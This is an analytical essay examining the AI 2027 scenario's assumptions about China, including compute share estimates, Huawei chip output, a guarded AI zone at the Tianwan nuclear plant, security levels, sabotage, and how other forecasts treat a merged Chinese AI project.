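A later estimate supports the same conclusion. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* used customs records to estimate where the world's chips had ended up, rather than who had bought them. It found that since 2022, 72% of AI compute had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China. The figure for China is probably the best one to compare with AI 2027, because it is based on where the chips are. It is a little below the story's 12% for mid-2026 and equal to its 10% for August 2027.

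The total is higher if rented chips count as well. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, compares estimates that two colleagues made without seeing each other's numbers. One added up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and access to Western cloud services, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other estimated how much compute China's AI industry would need for the work it does, and got 2.8 million. The second author admits to a good deal of guesswork and warns that both estimates could be wrong by similar amounts. Both are close to the story's 3 million, but the cloud chips in the first estimate couldn't go into a guarded zone in China.

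The figure of about 11.5% that some people use for China is its share of the electricity that AI datacenters can draw, measured in gigawatts. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the supplement to a scenario about AI in Europe, uses this measure because it is more useful for planning power grids. It puts the same Chinese hardware at only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. The ratio of the two shares implies that Chinese datacenters draw about 2.3 times as much power per H100-equivalent as the world average. The 11.5% is close to AI 2027's 12% only by coincidence and shouldn't count as support for that figure.

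These are all estimates of China's total computing power, and they don't show that anyone has gathered it in one place. The fictional zone has 2 million H100-equivalents in February 2027. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a large real site, Huawei's datacenter in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000.

On these numbers, a real merger would start from a weaker position than the one in the story. If China has 10% of the world's compute and the project gets three-quarters of it, as it does in the story in August 2027, the project would have 7.5%, about half of the 15% a leading American company would have. If smuggling is at the low end of Epoch AI's range, China would have closer to 7% and the project about 5%, a third of its competitor's compute. In both cases the project would have much more compute than any single Chinese company, so the argument for pooling would still apply.

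### The dispute over Chinese chips

Soon after AI 2027 came out, some readers complained that Dean's supplement had ignored China's ability to make its own chips. A week after publication, Huawei announced CloudMatrix 384, a computing system that seemed to prove them right.

Huawei's CloudMatrix connects 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks with very fast links. The comparable Nvidia system connects 72 chips, according to Epoch AI's report on whether Huawei can catch up. The largest models don't fit on one chip, so they run slowly if the chips that share them have to wait for each other's data. This matters for AI 2027, which relies on very large models that think fast. Huawei is trying to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. If this works, a Chinese project might do better with its chips than their individual performance suggests.

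The critics were right about what was missing from the supplement. Dean's section forecasting chip production covers TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the memory makers SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, but no Chinese factories. Dean mentions SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, only in the section on who gets the chips, saying that it is increasing production but is years behind in efficiency.

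AI 2027 includes Chinese chips in its compute totals. The 2 million Huawei chips mentioned in a footnote make up more than half of the compute that China adds in the year to mid-2026. The forecast doesn't explain why the number isn't higher.

According to the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, CloudMatrix needs about twice as much silicon wafer and memory area to match Nvidia's performance, which might make it about twice as expensive to manufacture. It also wasn't really a Chinese product at the time, because the wafers came from TSMC and the memory from Samsung. If Huawei had to switch to SMIC's wafers and Chinese memory, the cost disadvantage could grow. Chinese companies were already spending only about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025, and they were paying about 60% more for their compute than they would have without sanctions, and connecting the chips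 more cleverly doesn't solve either problem.

More recent evidence mostly supports this reply. According to a teardown cited by Epoch AI, the Ascend 910C contained processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had been stockpiling and smuggling these parts, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei has adapted its newer chip, the Ascend 950, to the shortage. It made the processors smaller, probably because SMIC's factories produce more defects and a smaller piece of silicon is less likely to have one. It also designed one version to use slower memory that a Chinese company can make in large quantities. This version accounts for about half of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

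Those 1.5 million chips come to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the roughly 23 million that Nvidia produces in the year. Epoch AI thinks that memory is the main bottleneck, and that Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone. It considers connecting chips the area in which Huawei competes best, but thinks that Huawei's immature software makes its chips perform worse in practice than on paper.

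AI 2027, if anything, overestimated the number of Huawei chips. It has 2 million in the year to mid-2026. Epoch AI estimates 800,000 in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026, and half of each adds up to about 1.15 million. The overestimate in compute is smaller, because Epoch AI's figures for 2026 imply almost 0.6 H100-equivalents per chip, compared with 0.4 in the story. At that rate, Huawei would have supplied about 680,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 800,000 in the story.

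China's bigger problem is how fast everyone else is adding chips. Dean expected all the world's chipmakers to produce 25 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and Nvidia alone is now close to that. Broadcom also shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, which is more than twice what Huawei makes in a year. To keep 10% of the world's compute, China would have to add well over 2 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and Huawei can supply less than half of that. The rest would have to come from smuggling or legal imports, and legal imports depend on both governments. Official Nvidia sales to China stopped in 2025 after the US tightened its controls, but Epoch AI reported that by April 2026 the company was preparing to sell China its more powerful H200.

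*Why America Wins*, from the AI Futures Project, forecasts that China could make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if the US keeps enforcing its sanctions poorly, or in the late 2030s if it enforces them well. The paper says China would be in a strong position if AI took off in the 2030s instead of 2027. But the merger in AI 2027 has to be nearly complete by mid-2027, and by then Chinese factories could add only a little to what DeepCent gets from pooling.

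## Why put the project in a guarded zone at a nuclear power plant?

In AI 2027, China builds the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) mainly because it fears American sabotage. Secrecy becomes important later, after China steals Agent-2. The zone is probably at a nuclear plant for the electricity, but AI 2027 never states this, and in the story China runs short of chips long before it runs short of power.

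### What the zone is for

China creates the zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant in mid-2026, when it starts the merger. The zone combines a "mega-datacenter" for DeepCent with secure offices and housing. The researchers are relocating there by early 2027, according to *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), another of the scenario's research supplements.

The AI Futures Project writes that by February 2027 DeepCent has airgapped the zone, or disconnected it from outside networks. Foreign hackers therefore can't break in over the internet, and nobody can send a stolen model out that way. DeepCent has also siloed its computers and staff, so that a spy among them could pass on only a small part of the work.

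The air gap makes it harder to split tasks among several datacenters, which the companies had started to do a few months earlier as part of the merger. Splitting tasks is easiest with fast links between sites, but once the zone closes its links, somebody has to carry the data in and out on drives. That would work for moving a finished model, since Dean expects a frontier model's weights to take up about 10 terabytes in April 2027, but it would be much too slow if two sites had to update the same model together constantly. This may be one reason why DeepCent uses its chips outside the zone only for less sensitive work.

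Dean also explains why preventing sabotage is the main motive. Until early 2027 DeepCent is about six months behind, so it has few ideas that would help the Americans, and Chinese companies gain more from sharing ideas with one another than from keeping them secret. He expects them to do little to protect their algorithms until the stolen weights bring them close to OpenBrain. But a lagging project can still lose months to an attack that corrupts its data or breaks its code. In the story, Chinese leaders worry from mid-2026 that such attacks could decide the race.

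The AI Futures Project claims only that in mid-2026 the zone has enough power capacity for what would be the largest single-site cluster in the world, and that China is at least a year away from having the chips to use it all.

### Could Tianwan power it?

Tianwan is on the Yellow Sea coast near Lianyungang, a port city in Jiangsu province a little over 400 km north of Shanghai. Its seventh reactor entered commercial operation on 1 December 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Seventh unit at Tianwan site commissioned* (2026), and the eighth should follow in 2027.

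AI 2027 calls Tianwan the largest nuclear power plant in the world, which was premature. The ranking in nuclear-news' *Tianwan moves step closer to becoming world’s biggest nuclear power plant* (2026) puts it second, with 7.9 GW from seven reactors, behind Japan's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa with 8.2 GW. In mid-2026, when the fictional zone opens, Tianwan had six reactors in commercial operation and about 6.6 GW, slightly less than two other Chinese plants. It will take first place when the eighth reactor brings it to about 9.1 GW. (Most of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's reactors are idle, so Tianwan already produces more electricity.)

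The table compares the zone's needs with the plant's capacity. The last row comes from Dean's compute supplement, which forecasts how much power AI datacenters worldwide need per H100-equivalent.

| | February 2027 | August 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the zone | 2 million H100-equivalents | 5 million H100-equivalents |
| Power draw | 2 GW | 4 GW |
| Share of Tianwan's capacity | 25% | 44% with eight reactors, 51% with seven |
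| Power per H100-equivalent | 1 kW | 0.8 kW |
| World average per H100-equivalent | 0.7 kW (2026) | 0.55 kW (2027) |

The plant is big enough, but other people already use its electricity. Drawing 4 GW for a full year, the zone would use 35 TWh, half of what World Nuclear News expects all eight reactors to generate. China National Nuclear Corporation, which owns half of the company that runs Tianwan, says 550 TWh is enough for about 150 million Chinese households for a year. By that measure, the zone would use as much electricity as nine or ten million households.

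The two newest reactors would cover part of the zone's power demand. In *田湾核电7号机组正式投产*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, Mao and Gao (2026) put the seventh reactor's output at nearly 10 TWh a year, or about 1.1 GW on average. If the eighth produces as much, the two could supply the 2 GW that the zone needs in February 2027, though the eighth may not be ready by then. The next 2 GW would have to come from reactors that already feed the East China grid, and Jiangsu would need to replace that power. The government could presumably arrange this, since it can send nearly all of its new AI chips to one place.

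An existing plant is also the only nuclear option that would be ready in time. Tianwan's seventh reactor took five and a half years from the start of construction in May 2021 to commercial operation, while DeepCent needs its first 2 GW within months. But a strong grid connection would be just as quick and wouldn't require a reactor nearby. DeepCent would probably want that connection anyway, because each reactor has to shut down every year or two for refueling. AI 2027 doesn't specify whether the datacenter takes its power directly from the plant or from the grid.

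The power figures also give a rough idea of how good the zone's chips are. In February 2027 the zone needs 1 kW per H100-equivalent, the world average for 2024 in Dean's forecast. This fits the story's assumption that Chinese chips are about three years behind.

The August figure is harder to explain. Since February the zone has gained 3 million H100-equivalents but only 2 GW of power draw, or 0.67 kW each. By Dean's numbers, Nvidia's B200 needs 0.68 kW per H100-equivalent. Nearly all of the new chips would therefore have to be about as efficient as Nvidia's, although Huawei had been supplying most of China's new compute. Rounding could account for this, because the story gives the zone's power only in whole gigawatts.

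A real zone of this size would probably need more than 4 GW. If Chinese datacenters draw 2.3 times the world average per H100-equivalent, as the Europe 2031 figures imply, 5 million H100-equivalents would need about 6.3 GW, or 70% of Tianwan's capacity with all eight reactors running. The plant could still supply that much, but it would have much less left for Jiangsu.

### Where China really builds

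China's policy for siting datacenters, "Eastern Data, Western Computing", favors a different part of the country, the west. In 2022 the government approved ten datacenter clusters in eight regions, hoping to shift computing from the crowded east to western provinces with cheap land and electricity. The policy sends work that can wait to the west and keeps services that must respond to users immediately near the big coastal cities.

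By this logic, DeepCent's zone should be in the west. It has no connection to the outside, so its distance from users doesn't matter, and a model can be trained anywhere. None of the ten clusters is at a nuclear plant. All of China's commercial nuclear plants are on the coast, so a planner who insisted on nuclear power would have to give up the western sites.

One of the ten clusters is at Horinger, Huawei's datacenter site in Inner Mongolia. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Horinger had about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site. That American site would have between 1.1 and 1.2 million H100-equivalents. China would need about 25 Horingers to match the fictional zone in February 2027 and more than 60 to match it in August, so the zone would start out with much more capacity than any datacenter in the world.

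Horinger is weak evidence against the zone, since nobody has ordered Huawei's competitors to send their chips there. It's better evidence about location, because it shows that a Chinese company that wanted a very large AI site chose a place with cheap power, far from the sea.

Many of the researchers live in or near Shanghai and Hangzhou, and might mind moving to Tianwan, in Jiangsu, less than moving to Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. But Horinger is close to Hohhot, which is about two hours from Beijing by high-speed train, so researchers from Beijing might well prefer it.

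Tianwan's links to Russia also make it an odd place for China's most secret project. World Nuclear News reports that Russia supplied the first four reactors and that the seventh and eighth are also Russian VVER models. A Russian factory made the eighth reactor's first load of fuel, according to nuclear-news. In 2027 Russian engineers would presumably be helping to start up that reactor while DeepCent's researchers were moving in nearby. China could keep the two groups apart, but a planner worried about spies would probably prefer a site without foreign contractors.

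AI 2027 could have put the zone in Inner Mongolia with the same chips, security and date. Apart from the power supply, nothing in the zone requires a nuclear plant.

### How one site helps with security

The best argument for a single site is that DeepCent can cut it off from outside networks without stopping the work, because most of the chips that need to exchange data are there. OpenBrain doesn't have that option after the theft. The AI Futures Project explains in a footnote that the simplest reliable way to prevent another theft would be to close every fast connection out of the datacenters. But in March 2027 OpenBrain has three huge datacenters producing training data and two more updating the model's weights, and the sites involved in training have to exchange weights quickly. So it keeps those links open, monitors them more closely and adds a layer of encryption.

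Dean rates the project's security on a scale from the research organization RAND, based on the strongest attacker the project can withstand. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 stops criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees, and level 5 stops the world's most capable governments, even if they spend up to a billion dollars and assign a thousand experts. In Dean's version, a project reaches a level if it has a 95% chance of stopping that kind of attacker from stealing its weights within two months.

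His forecasts follow the race ending:

| | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCent's security level for weights | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| OpenBrain's security level for weights | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepCent staff who know its main secrets | 1,000 | 400 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Spies or coerced people among them | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| How much the US slows DeepCent | under 1% | 2% | 3% | 10% | 40% |
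| How much China slows OpenBrain | under 1% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |

DeepCent starts behind OpenBrain on security and overtakes it by April 2027. Dean attributes this partly to the merger, which brings in government help at least half a year before OpenBrain gets any. He expects DeepCent to reach security level 5 quickly, a few months before OpenBrain. In a November 2024 poll at an AI security workshop, only 6 of 27 people thought a government that made AI security its top defense priority could get a whole frontier project to level 5 within six months. Dean allows about twelve months from level 3, and a single site would make that easier.

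This security has a drawback that AI 2027 doesn't discuss. China is merging its companies so that its best researchers can share what they know, but over the same period the number of people at DeepCent with access to its most valuable recent ideas falls from 1,000 to 400, and then to 100. This matters less by mid-2027, when AIs are doing most of the research. In late 2026 humans still do most of it, and a researcher who had just left Alibaba for the collective might learn less about the national project than she used to know about Alibaba's.

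Dean's estimates of spies are also rough. He adjusted the Chinese figures based partly on a January 2025 poll of ten people. They gave a government project with 200 top researchers about a 51% chance of containing a foreign spy or coerced person if it was American, and 32% if it was Chinese. A lower chance for China seems reasonable, since China has more control over its researchers' lives and fewer of them are foreign. But ten people's guesses are weak evidence for the claim that DeepCent gets rid of its last spy in May 2027, three months before OpenBrain does.

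### What one site puts at risk

After the theft of Agent-2, the US President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they fail to do serious, immediate damage. The zone's defenses are less effective later. In the slowdown ending, attacks and the threat of them slow DeepCent by about 25% in December 2027 and by 40% in February 2028. In the race ending, they slow it by 40% two months earlier, because OpenBrain never pauses and its AI is much better at hacking by then.

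Dean compares the two sides' AIs by their "hacking horizon". An AI with a 100-hour horizon can solve half of the hacking tasks that would take five top professionals 100 hours. OpenBrain's horizon is four times as long as DeepCent's in August 2027 and 50 times as long in December. Dean again relies on his ten respondents, who thought the United States would need about a 23-fold advantage to gain an extra month's lead within three months. The 40% is therefore an informed guess about untried attacks by AIs that didn't exist when he wrote.

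An air gap becomes less useful against such an opponent because the zone still needs new chips, data, people and electricity from outside, and each of these gives an attacker an opportunity. The AI Futures Project lists the chip supply, the staff and the power supply as the most promising targets for disrupting the zone in February 2028. DeepCent's own caution also causes some of the slowdown. For example, it has to test a dataset many times in case someone has poisoned it with material that would damage the model.

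These losses could matter more than the story suggests. In February 2028 of the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's AI has a research multiplier of 200 and DeepCent's has 150. Dean treats a slowdown as the share of the multiplier that the other side takes away. If the main story does the same, DeepCent would have a multiplier of 250 without its 40% slowdown, and China would be ahead. AI 2027 credits OpenBrain's lead to its compute, but on these numbers it would also need the sabotage. (Dean's one worked example doesn't match his table. He has Chinese sabotage reducing OpenBrain's multiplier from 27.78 to 25 in August 2027, which is a 10% slowdown. The table gives OpenBrain 3%, and the 10% belongs to DeepCent.)

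Separate companies might not do better, because their datacenters would have weaker defenses and would depend on links that attackers could use. But a successful attack on Alibaba would leave ByteDance's project running, while a bad dataset or a faulty update in the zone could stop most of China's AI research at once. The AI Futures Project concedes in a footnote that centralization brings "more risks from a single point of failure". DeepCent adds checks and failsafes in response, which take up more of its time.

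A single site is also an easier target for missiles than several. In August 2027, when the zone holds 60% of China's AI compute, the White House asks the Pentagon to plan physical attacks on Chinese datacenters as a last resort. Secrecy can protect DeepCent's ideas, but it can't hide a site that uses 4 GW. The zone is on the Yellow Sea coast, which American forces could reach more easily than Inner Mongolia.

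The reactors might deter an attack. A US president willing to bomb a datacenter might hesitate if a miss could spread radiation over Jiangsu, and perhaps as far as Korea. China would be relying on that hesitation while keeping its best researchers and most of its AI chips beside the reactors. AI 2027 doesn't discuss this risk, although American officials in the story are already considering such strikes.

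## Do other forecasts of the late 2020s assume a single Chinese project?

The merged lab seems to be AI 2027's own idea. Other forecasts for the same years also include a Chinese government that wants to win and Chinese developers who copy American work, and in most of them China is short of chips. But they describe several companies doing the research, or refer only to "China" without saying how the work is organized.

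The earliest of these forecasts is *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript that Leopold Aschenbrenner released in June 2024. It argues that AGI could come as soon as 2027 and determine which country dominates the world. Lawfare noted that Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team and was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund to back this thesis. Three days after AI 2027 came out, Yitz (2025) posted *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* on the forum LessWrong. It keeps AI 2027's technical assumptions but changes the politics, so that a war over Taiwan delays progress.

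OpenAI's newsletter, *The Prompt* (2025), introduced four futures, with the United States leading in some and China in others. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) has two scenarios, one in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and one in which they are only a few months ahead. Europe 2031 covers the same years from a European point of view, and AI 2040, published on 9 July 2026, is a new scenario from the AI 2027 team.

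### Who does the research

In "The Free World Must Prevail", the chapter on China in *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects "extraordinary efforts" once the Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", but he describes no merger. His argument requires only a determined state that can build power stations and spy effectively, so he doesn't discuss how China would organize its labs. He compares China to Google, which looked far behind OpenAI when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 but was competing seriously a year and a half later. He doesn't mention that Google combined its two main AI labs in that time, which would have been a useful precedent for a merger. The next chapter, "The Project", forecasts an AGI effort run by the American government.

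Both of Anthropic's scenarios include several Chinese labs. Anthropic complains that only three of China's 13 top labs had published any safety evaluation results. In the scenario where China does well, Huawei and Alibaba each have datacenters all over the world in 2028. Anthropic calls the whole Chinese AI industry "CCP-controlled", meaning that the Party has jurisdiction over the companies and would get first use of anything dangerous they built. The Chinese military already buys DeepSeek's models, for example. A merger would add little to that kind of control, but it would pool the companies' chips, a possibility Anthropic doesn't discuss.

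The wording of OpenAI's *AI Global Scenario Planning* is closer to AI 2027's. It lists "centralized industrial coordination" among China's strengths, but the same sentence mentions better Chinese models from "multiple AI companies". The coordination appears alongside state spending and subsidized infrastructure, so it sounds more like ordinary Chinese industrial policy than a single lab.

The closest parallel to AI 2027's merger is in Yitz's story. After China invades Taiwan, it pools its available resources in an all-out attempt to beat the United States to AGI. Yitz doesn't specify whose resources these are, and no companies merge. DeepCent trains its best model, A1, on most of its own servers. The state clearly has a say, because "China" later decides to release A1 to the public instead of keeping it as a secret military project. But Yitz borrowed DeepCent from AI 2027, so the story is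 weak independent support for a single project. One commenter, StanislavKrym, went further and imagined both DeepCent and OpenBrain working with their former rivals, but he was also building on AI 2027.

AI 2040 is the most interesting case because it comes from the team behind AI 2027. Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that existing companies keep training models in the early 2030s, and he names Alibaba and DeepSeek as the Chinese ones. These companies are working under a US-China deal that caps how capable models may be and makes AI research public, so the labs can already read each other's work and have little reason to merge. Their staying separate therefore doesn't retract the merger in AI 2027. AI 2040 is also a recommendation, although Alexander says that everyone except the Americans still has to behave believably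 in it.

AI 2040 does warn of a secret Chinese project, but only a small one. It estimates that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and that a project using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement criticized the scenario for a different reason, doubting that a government that really believed in superintelligence would leave it to private companies. The comment was about Washington, but the argument applies at least as well to Beijing, and it's probably the best general reason to expect the Chinese government to take over the country's labs in some form.

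Some forecasts don't commit to either a single Chinese project or several. A RAND report describes eight scenarios for the geopolitics of AGI and allows for either centralized or decentralized development. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* also describes eight possible worlds and leaves open whether China races at all. AI 2027 tells a single story, so it has to specify who runs the Chinese project.

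Anthropic and OpenAI may also have less reason to include a merger in their forecasts because they picture a different contest. In AI 2027, the first side to build superintelligence wins, so it makes sense to devote every chip and researcher to one model. Anthropic warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. It thinks model capability matters most, but that China could make up for slightly worse models by adopting them faster at home and selling them cheaply abroad. OpenAI considers similar factors. DataFunTalk's *What OpenAI’s Analysis Reveals About the US‑China AI Race* lists them as computing autonomy, market share and domestic adoption, and counts two of the four futures as possible Chinese wins. If Beijing cares about customers, it has good reason to keep Alibaba and DeepSeek as separate companies with separate products. This doesn't explain why Aschenbrenner's forecast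 has no merger, since its finish line is as definite as AI 2027's.

### Where the chips come from

Many of these forecasts, though not all, assume that China will remain short of chips. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought China could get around the shortage. Chinese factories could already make 7-nanometer chips, the generation of Nvidia's A100, and he saw a "very reasonable chance" that they could do so at large scale within a few years. He expected electricity to be the bottleneck for the biggest datacenters, and China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States had in total.

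Aschenbrenner also argued that expensive chips wouldn't hurt China much. By his figures, manufacturing is less than 20% of the price of an Nvidia chip, since the rest is mostly profit, and chips are 50–60% of the cost of a datacenter. Manufacturing is therefore about a tenth of the total, so tripling its cost would make the datacenter only about a fifth more expensive. The arithmetic holds as long as China can make enough chips, but he called the quantity "a critical open question" and noted that China was still using Western memory. Both caveats turned out to matter more than the price. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei's output of computing power falls to 2% of Nvidia's in 2027.

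Anthropic treats chips as China's main weakness, and its two scenarios differ mostly in how well the United States exploits it. In the scenario where China nearly catches up, its labs use smuggled chips, chips bought under looser export rules, and chips rented in foreign datacenters. Renting is legal because US export law covers selling chips but not renting time on them. In the other scenario, the United States closes these routes. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with stronger restrictions, the United States would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

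That number compares countries, and a merger would change the comparison between companies. If the US had 11 times China's compute and nobody else had any, China would have about 8% of the world's total. A project that got three-quarters of China's share, as DeepCent does in August 2027, would have about 6%. A leading American company with 15–20% would have about two or three times as much compute as that project. Anthropic's more hopeful scenario therefore depends more than Anthropic acknowledges on China's labs staying separate, or on the Americans pooling their chips too.

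In the story by Yitz, China starts with old and smuggled chips, as in AI 2027, and invades Taiwan to fix the problem. The invasion mostly succeeds, but TSMC engineers destroy their own factory. Both countries start building replacements, which will take more than four years by even the most optimistic projections. China has pooled its resources by then but gains little because few new chips are available. DeepCent's A1 triples the speed of research, but progress then becomes very slow.

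Europe 2031 forecasts that China will rely increasingly on its own hardware. If Europe built many more datacenters, Europe 2031 expects the American share of the world's AI compute to fall by about nine percentage points and the Chinese share by only about 1.5, because China is "actively decoupling" from Western chips and has less to lose when they go elsewhere. Its compute forecast has China's share, measured in electricity, rising to about 15% of a world total of about 370 GW by 2031. That would give China around 55 GW, six times the capacity of the Tianwan nuclear plant with all eight reactors. A single Chinese project might still be possible in 2031, but it would have to be spread across several sites.

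The 15% figure comes partly from the AI 2027 team. An earlier draft of the Europe 2031 forecast reports that the AI Futures Project now assumes China's share will rise from 11% in 2026 to almost 16% by the end of the decade, but in AI 2027 it was falling. If AI takes off a few years later than in AI 2027, China might have less need to merge its labs.

### How China copies American work

Every one of these forecasts that explains how Chinese labs keep up has them depending on American research, though they disagree about the method. Aschenbrenner expects theft. The most valuable secrets are the recipes for training a model, and he thinks someone could pass on the important parts in an hour-long phone call. Chinese engineers already know how to do large training runs, so they could use what they heard. Stealing the weights of an AI that can do AI research would be even worse, since China could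 then start its own intelligence explosion without having trained anything. Roughly this happens in AI 2027, where China steals the weights of Agent-2. In the story by Yitz, China also steals American weights and nearly every important breakthrough, and the American researchers are mostly unconcerned.

Anthropic is more worried about distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese labs open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect these outputs, and also use American models as tools in their own research. A stolen model file immediately gives the thief all of the model's abilities. Distillation is slower and doesn't work on a model that a company keeps to itself, so a country that relies on it will usually be behind. The two methods also call for different defenses. Aschenbrenner wants American labs to guard their secrets tightly, while Anthropic wants help catching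 fraudulent customers and a law making clear that distillation attacks are illegal.

Using fake accounts or stolen files doesn't require a merged lab. Several companies can each run their own fake accounts, and a spy agency can give a stolen file to any company it chooses. Kokotajlo holds that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, according to the summary of his July 2026 interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). In AI 2040, there is nothing left to steal because the deal makes the research public and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

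### When China gets serious

AI 2027 and *Situational Awareness* both treat China's commitment to AGI as still to come. Aschenbrenner expects it as AI starts to automate software engineering and companies reach valuations of $10 trillion. He admits that the Chinese government might be incompetent or stifle AI with regulation because it feels threatened, but he wouldn't count on it. Anthropic and OpenAI, writing later, describe the Chinese government as already committed. Anthropic points to tens of billions of dollars of state money for AI and chips, some of it from programs that began years before the export controls.

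Vladimir Nesov dissented early, in an April 2025 comment on Yitz's story. He thought that if reliable AI agents failed to arrive by 2027, Chinese companies would be 10 to 100 times behind in training compute, mostly because AI wouldn't have become a priority.

The dates vary by a few years. Aschenbrenner expects AGI around 2027, and Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028. In AI 2040, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the US and China hadn't made a deal in 2029. China agrees partly because it is losing and prefers an enforced tie. A later date would give Beijing more time to carry out a merger, which takes only about a year in AI 2027.

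### How much the agreement is worth

The six forecasts agree that China will be short of compute in the next few years, but they aren't all independent. Yitz took the technical assumptions from AI 2027, Europe 2031 built on the AI 2027 team's chip forecasts, and that team also wrote AI 2040.

Anthropic and OpenAI also have something to gain from their forecasts. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and accuses them of copying American models. It wants tighter export controls, action against distillation and government help in selling American AI abroad, all of which would be good for its business. OpenAI wants the United States to invest heavily in AI infrastructure, according to its newsletter, and its scenarios give readers a reason to agree. These interests don't make the companies' claims about chips wrong, and Anthropic can point out that executives at top Chinese labs also complain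 about the chip shortage.

These interests make the omission of a merger more informative. A secret Chinese project with most of the country's chips would be a very effective story for a company that wanted to alarm Washington, but Anthropic doesn't tell it. It may think a merger is unlikely by 2028. Aschenbrenner doesn't mention a merger either, but that is weaker evidence because he wrote about China as if it were already one player.

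### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | Who leads in China | Do the labs merge? | Source of compute | Copying of US work | Main dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | DeepCent, backed by the Party | Yes | Huawei chips, smuggling, legal imports | Steals Agent-2's weights | Merger from mid-2026, theft in February 2027 |
| Situational Awareness | The Party; no lead company | None described | Chinese 7-nanometer chips, plentiful power | Steals algorithms or weights | AGI around 2027 |
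| Yitz | The state and DeepCent | Pools resources; no merger described | Old and smuggled chips | Steals breakthroughs and weights | Invasion in late 2026, A1 in early 2027 |
| *AI Global Scenario Planning* | Several companies, with state coordination | Progress comes from several companies | Subsidized infrastructure, with chip shortages | Not among its three main factors | The next few years |
| Anthropic | Several labs under Party control | No | Smuggling, foreign datacenters, looser export rules | Distillation | 2028 |
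| AI 2040, as told by Astral Codex Ten | Existing companies, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek | Companies stay separate under the deal | Monitored datacenters, joint control of new chips | Research is public | Deal in 2029, superintelligence in 2040 |
| Europe 2031, compute forecast | Counts countries, not companies | Not covered | Increasingly its own chips | Not covered | 15% of world compute by 2031 |

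## By December 2026, was Beijing doing what the scenario supposed?

Mostly it wasn't. During 2026 the Chinese state invested in DeepSeek, restricted foreign travel by leading AI researchers and pushed companies to use Chinese chips. But nobody reported a merger of the leading AI companies, and by October three more big companies were training their own models.

AI 2027 makes four claims about China in 2026 that people outside the government can at least try to check. China's leader decides to pursue AGI at full force, the AI companies have to share their work, they begin to merge around one company, and the state sends most new AI chips to one place. Some of these would be much easier to keep secret than others.

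### Has the leadership decided to go all out?

The best case for the scenario comes from Johnson, who traces Chinese AI policy from the 2017 AI plan to 2025. In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, Xi Jinping told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. In June the industry ministry told its units to plan general and industry-specific large models together. In August China's cabinet published "AI Plus", a plan for putting AI into every part of the economy, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. Some cities had started earlier. Beijing's city government helped found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) in 2020, and the city's 2023 AI policy included "exploring new paths toward AGI".

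Johnson sees frontier research and widespread deployment as parts of one strategy. Deployment brings in money and political support, and frontier research gives China technology that no foreign government can cut off. So officials who talk mostly about factories and hospitals may still want AGI. This is a good reply to analysts who doubt Beijing's interest in AGI simply because officials talk so much about deployment.

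Johnson's evidence is weaker on what officials mean by AGI. He acknowledges that Xi didn't use the term in 2018, and he counts the AI Plus plan's support for agents and large models as support for "applied AGI". The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would cover an ordinary chatbot. In December 2023, Inner Mongolia held a *tongyong rengong zhineng* competition for over 120 companies. Johnson treats this as part of the push for AGI, but the local officials may only have wanted new software businesses.

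*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) reports that the state pays for institutes whose stated purpose is to build AGI. Researchers in Wuhan are trying "embodiment", in which an AI learns by acting in a real environment or a close simulation of one, rather than from a fixed collection of text as a large language model does. In May 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a platform that would put AI into the city's industry. Peking University followed in November 2022 with a second institute, which built a "social simulator" that combines data on individuals, groups and public services to model a virtual society of millions of people. Officials could use it to try out policies, and the AI is supposed to learn from how people behave. The developers also want to give the AI Party-approved values to guide what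 it explores.

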